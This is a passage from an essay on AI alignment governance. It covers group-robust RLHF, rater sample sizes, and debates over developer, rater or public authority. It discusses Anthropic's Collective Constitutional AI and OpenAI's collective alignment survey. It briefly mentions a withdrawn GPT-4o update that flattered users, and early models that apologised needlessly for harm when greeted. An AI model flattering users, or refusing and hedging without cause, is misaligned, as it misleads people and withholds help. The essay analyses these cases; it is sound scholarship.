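Another approach keeps every group in the data but changes the training objective. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) show in *MaxMin-RLHF* that a single reward model learns an average of groups' preferences, weighted by how much feedback each group gives. They prove that the model's error on a distinctive group's preferences has a minimum size, which grows as the group's share shrinks.

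An experiment with film reviews illustrates this. Most of the simulated feedback favoured positive reviews regardless of length, while a minority favoured short reviews regardless of tone. A system trained on a single reward wrote positive reviews but did not keep them short. A review can be both positive and short, so the system could have met the minority's preference without going against the majority's.

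Chakraborty and colleagues instead identify groups of raters from patterns in their choices and fit a separate reward model to each group. They then train the system to make the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible. Ramesh and colleagues apply a similar idea to methods that train directly on preference pairs. Their algorithm gives more weight to the group whose preferences the system currently predicts worst, and it needs a group label on every rating.

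In the 70/30 example, suppose one model has to predict both groups' choices without knowing which group a person belongs to. Each group's loss is the average of −log P over the answers its members chose.

| Training aim | Predicted chance of "warm" | Loss, warm group | Loss, blunt group | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average loss | 70% | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| Lowest loss for the worst-served group | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

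The second aim removes the reward gap between the two answers. This helps the blunt group but makes predictions worse on average, and Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method can be too cautious in this way. The result would be the same if only 1 per cent of people preferred bluntness, because each group counts equally. Whoever draws the boundaries between groups therefore has a lot of power, and could, for example, make a tiny group of users who enjoy racist jokes count as much as everyone else.

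Ramesh and colleagues partly avoid this trade-off by including the group in the prompt, so that the system can answer each group differently. The finished system then needs each user's group as an input, and people may not want to disclose it.

In group-robust training, raters report what their own group prefers and are not asked to consider what would be good for everyone. This makes them somewhat like the ambassadors whom Burke contrasted with members of Parliament. The developer has to consider the common good when it decides which groups deserve protection.

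### How many raters an item needs

A developer that claims to know what a population thinks of a particular answer needs far more than three to five raters. For a random sample, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is:

margin ≈ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With about 100 raters, a developer can estimate the share of people who prefer one answer with a margin of error of 10 percentage points or less, and with about 400 the margin is 5 points. To find out only which side is in the majority, and be right 95 per cent of the time, the developer needs about 15 raters when the public is split 70/30, but around 270 when the split is 55/45.

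By this standard, the 10 raters that Community Alignment guarantees for some prompts are enough to show that people disagree, but the margin of error for a 70/30 split is 28 points. For the 104 US raters who passed the DICES quality checks, the margin is about 9 points. For the 23 Black raters among them, it is 19 points, so comparisons between groups are reliable only when researchers combine many conversations. YouGov surveyed about 5,000 people per prompt, enough for precise estimates within each country as well. Aroyo and colleagues leave the ideal number of raters an open question.

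The formula assumes random sampling, but people who sign up for paid online rating work may be younger or more comfortable with technology than everyone else. It therefore overstates how precise samples of these workers are.

A developer that wants to train a reward model on the public's overall preferences doesn't need to know what the public thinks of each item. It can ask one randomly chosen person about each of 10,000 pairs. Each view's share of the labels will be roughly right across the whole dataset, as the first row of the table on majority labels shows, and the model will be trained on a wide range of answers. But with one label per pair, the developer can't see which pairs divide people. To find out, it could pay 100 raters to label each pair in a random sample of a few hundred. If the developer only wants raters to apply its guidelines, three to five per item may be enough, since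 the extra raters are only needed to catch mistakes.

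## Who has the right to decide: developer, rater or public

Even if a developer knew exactly what share of the public wanted the panicking speaker to get the warm answer, someone would still have to decide whether that preference should outweigh the developer's own rules or an expert's advice.

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, separate the question of who has the right to decide how an AI system should behave from the technical problem of making it behave that way. They think people often confuse the two. Neither RLHF nor constitutional AI determines who decides. A developer could get all the labels for RLHF from ethicists, although the technique looks democratic because it draws on many people's labels. Constitutional AI looks undemocratic because it starts from a written list of principles, but the public could write that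 list.

### The case for the developer's guidelines

Röttger and colleagues point out that written guidelines make explicit the view that raters apply, so other people can review it and object. For example, a critic who wants chatbots to be blunt with anxious people can challenge a written rule that requires warmth, but would have no rule to point to if the warmth came from thousands of unexplained preferences. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) makes a similar case for Constitutional AI, on the grounds that the public can debate a clear list of principles more easily than the opaque choices of crowdworkers.

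This argument works only if the developer publishes its guidelines. Facebook's moderation rules reached the public through a whistleblower. OpenAI released a first draft of its Model Spec in May 2024. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) says the draft reflected documentation the company was already using, so until then people had used ChatGPT at least partly under rules they couldn't read. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* now describes the document as a public reference point for understanding and criticising the company's approach. But raters may work from more detailed instructions than the published rules, and a critic would need to see both.

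Guidelines also make it clear whom to blame. Coyne argues that if raters only extend the designers' judgement, the developer keeps all of the responsibility for what its system does. If raters supply independent evidence or exercise authority, the developer has some grounds for not interfering, and the responsibility is shared. He thinks it may be better to keep the responsibility with the developer, so that somebody is always responsible for harm.

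A company can hand over a decision and still be responsible for the result, just as a school that lets its pupils vote on the lunch menu has to answer for it if the food makes them ill. That responsibility is a reason to settle liability in advance, but only a weak reason to keep the decision in the company.

Coyne also thinks developers have something like a property right in how their systems talk. They have a reputation to protect, and perhaps an interest in free speech. A bank may want a formal chatbot for the same reason it wants its clerks to wear suits. This seems right for most choices of tone, but the company's claim is weaker when tone affects people's lives, as it could with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew.

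The main objection to guidelines is that a few unelected people decide for everyone else. Röttger and colleagues warn that whoever chooses the view to encode may disregard minority beliefs if marginalised people take no part. Coyne sees a risk of elitism and paternalism.

A developer could claim the right to decide if it could prove that its rules were correct. Steingrüber and Baum argue that nobody can prove this, because reasonable people disagree about which rules are right and even about whether there is a right answer. This leaves what they call a "justificatory gap", which democratic procedures are supposed to fill with a political justification. On this view, rules can be legitimate without proof that they are correct if everyone affected has a say in them.

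### The case for raters' own views

When raters report their own views, some of the people the system affects get a say in it. Raters may also make better decisions than experts would. Steingrüber and Baum consider two versions of this second claim.

The first argument is that people know best what is good for them. Experts may have biases that harm groups they don't belong to, whereas members of those groups are unlikely to disadvantage themselves. The usual reply is that people sometimes vote against their own interests. Burke made the same point when he distinguished interest from opinion, and users' approval of flattery gives the reply some support.

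The second relies on Condorcet's jury theorem, which concerns votes on questions with a right answer. If voters judge independently and each is right more than half the time, a larger group is more likely to reach the right verdict. For example, if each of 101 raters is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time, but if each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 2 per cent.

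The theorem doesn't clearly favour the public, because it could also apply to a panel of experts, whose members might be right more often. It assumes that there is a right answer, so someone who wants the public to decide because nobody knows whether moral questions have right answers can't easily rely on it.

Raters are also a poor substitute for the public, because developers hire them and the pool is rarely representative. *Position* (2026), a paper on which values AI should follow, says that aligning AI to aggregate preferences means aligning it to whatever preferences happened to be sampled within the annotation budget. It adds that a fair procedure can still produce bad norms, since majorities have often endorsed discrimination. A representative pool of raters would fix the sampling problem, but it could still favour bad norms.

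### Election, deliberation and answerability

Burke's trustee is elected, hears the arguments before deciding and stays in close touch with constituents. Burke was less clear about whether a trustee must answer to them. He called his judgement "a trust from Providence" and said that he was answerable for abusing it, but didn't say that he was answerable to the voters of Bristol. In practice they could refuse to re-elect him.

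The table compares people who influence ratings with these conditions.

| Who decides | Election | Deliberation | Answerable to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who write guidelines | None | Possible, usually in private | Only through criticism, lost customers and the law |
| Raters who apply guidelines | None | Some, about what the rules mean | No, they answer to the developer |
| Hired raters who report their own views | None | Usually none | No |
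| App users who choose between two replies | None | None | No |
| Random, representative panel | A lottery instead | Only if the organiser arranges it | No, the public cannot remove members |

Some of these gaps matter more than others. Raters who apply guidelines don't claim a right to judge for themselves what is good for the public, so the conditions mostly concern the people who wrote the guidelines. Someone who only reports a preference may not have to meet the conditions either, since, as Burke told Bristol's electors, "To deliver an opinion, is the right of all men." The problem arises when a developer treats a set of opinions as a decision.

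A representative panel comes closest, because a lottery can stand in for an election and the organiser can give members time to hear both sides. The public cannot dismiss panel members, but short terms might partly make up for this, since a later panel could reverse an earlier one's decisions, especially if each panel published its reasons.

### Choosing by the kind of question

Coyne doesn't think one group should decide everything. His criterion is what makes an answer to the rater's question correct, if anything does.

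| Question | Coyne's example | Role he recommends | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Should the system sound excited or neutral? | Extend the developer's preferences, perhaps with evidence about customers | Nothing makes either tone correct, and the developer owns the product |
| Factual accuracy | Is this dose of a medicine correct? | Give evidence about the facts | The answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and the designers know no more than the raters |
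| Offensiveness | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | Give evidence about the community's views | The community's standards determine the answer |
| Political controversy | Should the system say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? | Decide with authority | Declining to answer raises questions of democratic legitimacy |

One chatbot answer can raise several of these questions. Coyne notes that even helpfulness combines separate qualities, such as correctness and length. In the presentation example, whether rehearsal helps is a question of fact, and how warm the answer should be is a question of style.

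The political example is the least convincing. Coyne accepts that who won the election is an objective fact, but thinks democratic input is needed to decide whether a chatbot should state it or decline to answer. If a panel voted to decline, people would not get an answer to a simple factual question. A panel seems better suited to questions such as whether a chatbot should volunteer an opinion on abortion, where more knowledge wouldn't end the disagreement.

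Someone also has to decide which row a question belongs in. The name a chatbot uses for a disputed island may seem a matter of style to the developer but a political matter to the people who live nearby. If the developer always decides the row, it can keep the right to settle any question it likes by calling it style.

Coyne sees a similar problem when qualities conflict, for instance when the more accurate answer is also the more offensive, because somebody has to set their relative weights. He replies that every reward model already contains such weights, even if nobody chose them deliberately, and that a developer can also ask whether the weights call for extension, evidence or authority. This is fair, but it means that a developer with a separate process for each quality could still determine the outcome through the weights.

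### Authority without control

Coyne's two conditions for raters' authority are a random or representative pool and the designers' consent. Consent explains why the designers should comply with a decision they dislike, but not why users should accept it, since users neither gave consent nor elected anyone. For users, the raters' authority depends entirely on how the organiser selected the raters.

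Coyne also says that such a panel may settle what counts as harmful only if its answer is a reasonable view of harm rather than of something else. He leaves open how the panel should count votes. Majority rule is the default, and he notes that losers have more reason to accept it when they vote on many issues and can expect to win some. The 30 per cent who prefer blunt answers have less reason to accept it if every vote is about tone and they always lose.

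Because designers rarely give explicit consent, a company can appear to have deferred to the public without being bound by the result. Coyne calls this kind of misattribution "responsibility laundering". An outsider could test for it by asking what the company promised before it saw the votes. If the company promised nothing and can drop any result it dislikes, it has run a consultation and is still responsible for the rules.

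Critics make the same charge about public participation more widely. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, discuss "participation-washing", in which a company uses people's involvement to legitimise what it already wanted to do. They use Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of participation. On the lowest rungs, citizens have no influence. In the middle, officials consult them but give their views little weight. At the top, citizens share or control the decision, including the choice of what to discuss. Maas and Moreno Inglés add that real control would include the power to refuse a system.

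A hired rater who reports a preference is probably on one of the middle rungs. The preference may well affect the model, but the developer chose the prompt, the two answers and how to use the result. A rater comparing a warm reply with a blunt one cannot say that anxious people should talk to a friend instead of a chatbot. In *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?*, Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues object that technology companies use the language of democracy without considering how to ensure collective governance.

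### Whether the public should take part at all

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes calls to involve more people in more decisions about AI. He argues that:

- the case for participation is weak, because AI doesn't need this kind of legitimation;
- it would overlap with existing structures of government;
- it uses a lot of resources, which leads to injustices;
- it is morally short-sighted and creates problems of its own;
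- it is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it.

His alternative is to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

In Maas and Moreno Inglés's account of the first objection, participation needs a justification because it takes time and money and may lead to worse decisions. The usual justification is that an institution coerces people, has pervasive effects on their lives and involves them in a system of cooperation. Himmelreich thinks AI does none of this by itself, because it coerces people only in places that were already coercive, such as courts, and its pervasive effects come from the society around it.

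Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people in digital societies can't opt out of AI, because medicine, finance and the courts now depend on it. They call this a broader kind of coercion. They also argue nobody can separate the effects of a technology from those of the society that uses it, since developers build values into a system and the system then reinforces them. They think representative groups should take part, but don't want everyone to take part in everything.

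For chatbots, the reply seems to stretch the idea of coercion. Someone who dislikes one chatbot's manner can usually try another, which is much easier than moving abroad to escape taxes. But switching helps only if the alternatives differ, and Meta's researchers found little variety in the values reflected in leading models' answers. A user who wanted a more traditional answer would have gained little by switching.

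Steingrüber and Baum think that coercion is still the most promising basis for public involvement. But they think supporters of this argument must show that alignment can coerce users, that this coercion is illegitimate, that a democratic procedure can justify it, and that expert decisions cannot prevent it. They favour combining expert judgement with public input, with safeguards against an AI monopoly. Those safeguards might do more than a panel of raters, because users who can leave depend less on any one developer's judgement.

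Whether public participation is too expensive depends on the kind of participation. Paying 1,000 people $20 an hour for two hours costs $40,000, which is very little for a leading developer. Bringing people together for several weekends in dozens of countries would cost far more and take up a lot of their time. Schuster and Kilov want AI to be democratically legitimate, but because of these demands they prefer indirect oversight (*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, 2025).

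Indirect oversight could also supply what a panel lacks. A legislature could require developers to publish their guidelines and explain how they choose raters, and voters could remove the legislators. This also fits Himmelreich's alternative, although legislators would know less about individual answers than raters do. The debate continues in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, where Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) list eight sceptical arguments that they consider misconceptions.

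### A constitution from the public

A developer can also split the decision by having the public help write the rules and having human raters or AI graders apply them. Those who apply the rules then have to be accurate but don't have to be representative of the public, and people can read the rules being applied. In Burke's terms, the raters or graders are delegates acting on the public's instructions.

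Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research group, tried this in 2023. They recruited 1,002 US adults as a representative sample by age, gender, income and geography, but couldn't match the sample by race because the survey company's tools didn't allow it (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*).

They also excluded people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, because participants in the pilot had submitted confused or irrelevant statements. The researchers assumed that this wouldn't bias the sample much, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT. But the screening questions, listed in Anthropic's post about the project, *Collective Constitutional AI*, were stricter. People had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the last month and read news about it in the last four months. The filter may therefore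 have removed most of the public, including many people who would later use chatbots or be affected by them.

Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements, by agreeing, disagreeing or passing, and add their own. They started from 21 example statements and had to vote on 30 statements before they could write one. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. Participants couldn't reply to each other, so the process was closer to a poll with open questions than to the deliberation Burke expected of Parliament.

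The Collective Intelligence Project then removed statements that it considered hateful, duplicate, irrelevant or unworkable, which left 275. To choose among these, the researchers sorted participants into two groups by how they voted, and gave each statement a score:

group-aware consensus = (share of group A who agree) × (share of group B who agree)

The lowest score among the statements they kept was about 0.72, which a statement would get if roughly 85 per cent of each group agreed with it. Suppose everyone in the larger group supports a rule but only 60 per cent of the smaller group does. The groups had 708 and 386 members in the raw data, so overall support would be about 86 per cent, but the rule would score 0.60 and fail. A rule with 86 per cent support in each group would score 0.74 and pass.

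*Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls this a kind of majority rule, which is only partly right, because the score lets a large minority block a rule that most people want. But it doesn't let a minority add a rule that most people reject, and it protects only the groups that the sorting happens to find. The score also favours uncontroversial rules. The public constitution left out both a statement that put the common good above individual rights and one that put individual liberty above collective welfare, so the public gave the model no instruction on that dispute.

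### From public rules to a trained model

Anthropic and its partner made many of the later decisions. They kept enough statements to cover 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, merged similar ones, and rewrote them in the form that training required. A statement such as "AI should not encourage racism" became part of a longer instruction to choose the response that least encourages racism or sexism. About half of the concepts and values in the public version overlapped with Anthropic's. The public version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

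The researchers trained one small model on each constitution. Anthropic reports that people found the two models equally helpful and harmless, and that both did equally well on language and mathematics tests. The public model showed less stereotype bias in all nine categories tested, with the largest reductions for disability and physical appearance. This is some evidence that the public's emphasis on accessibility influenced the model. The two models gave similar answers to political questions, and both sets of answers were closer to the views of liberals than of conservatives.

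Some technical choices may have mattered as much as the constitution. Early versions of both models apologised for being harmful when a user typed "hey", and the researchers fixed this by giving less weight to training data about harmlessness. They said the weighting mattered far more than they had expected, yet no participant voted on it. They also used the same prompts for both models, and later said this was probably a mistake because some of the public's principles may have had no relevant prompts.

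It is also hard to tell whether the graders were faithful delegates. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well a model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) said that nobody had yet investigated adherence to individual principles.

Coyne reads this arrangement as a mixture of authority and evidence, in which the AI extends the judgement of a representative body instead of the designers'. His two conditions were partly met. The sample was representative in some respects, and the researchers trained a model on rules the public had chosen, including some that differed from Anthropic's. But the model was experimental, and agreeing to be bound by the public's rules in a product with millions of users would be a much larger commitment.

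### OpenAI's public survey

OpenAI consulted the public differently. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the exercise that followed, which involved about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the US. Participants had to read English but could write in their own language.

Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. For each prompt, they ranked four answers, explained the ranking, and wrote and scored criteria for a good answer. OpenAI generated three of the answers to reflect different opinions and took the fourth from GPT-4o. Participants didn't read the Model Spec or vote on it.

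To compare these rankings with its rules, OpenAI had a language model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with that model about 80 per cent of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent figure is weaker evidence of public support than it sounds. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already learned from human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the rules. OpenAI also chose the prompts, and says this choice shaped the feedback.

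OpenAI next tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a language model suggested new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to the public's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a language model checked them against participants' written reasons. The researcher noticed that people would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But the researcher's method wouldn't work for millions of people, because no one could read all their responses.

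OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally and made the final decisions. It says that it adopted some changes (including clearer wording where the spec had been open to interpretation), deferred others, and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. Rules at the top of its hierarchy of instructions were the least likely to change. The reviewers also weighed risks that participants had no reason to consider when they ranked single answers, such as large-scale political persuasion aimed at individuals.

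Burke would have recognised that reason. A company that looks at the whole system can see the effect of giving an answer to millions of people, which someone who judges one answer at a time may miss. But OpenAI also has commercial interests. It gave participants no chance to hear its reasons and reconsider, and didn't ask them whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence about preferences but had no authority. OpenAI was fairly open about this. It described its internal review, published the data, and admitted that a process with so many automated parts might not be legitimate enough. So the charge of laundering responsibility doesn't fit well, although OpenAI also wrote that no single institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone, yet made the final decision itself.

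OpenAI says it is still investing in collective alignment, and some researchers want such efforts to go further. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, treat Anthropic's experiment and Meta's Community Forums as first steps towards democratic control of decisions that affect whole societies. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, review ten projects that OpenAI funded in 2023 to design procedures for public input, and suggest that other forms of participation might come from outside the technology industry. An outside organiser could choose the prompts and publish the results whether or not the developer liked them. But the developer would not have to train a model on what the public decided unless it had agreed to do so or a law required it.
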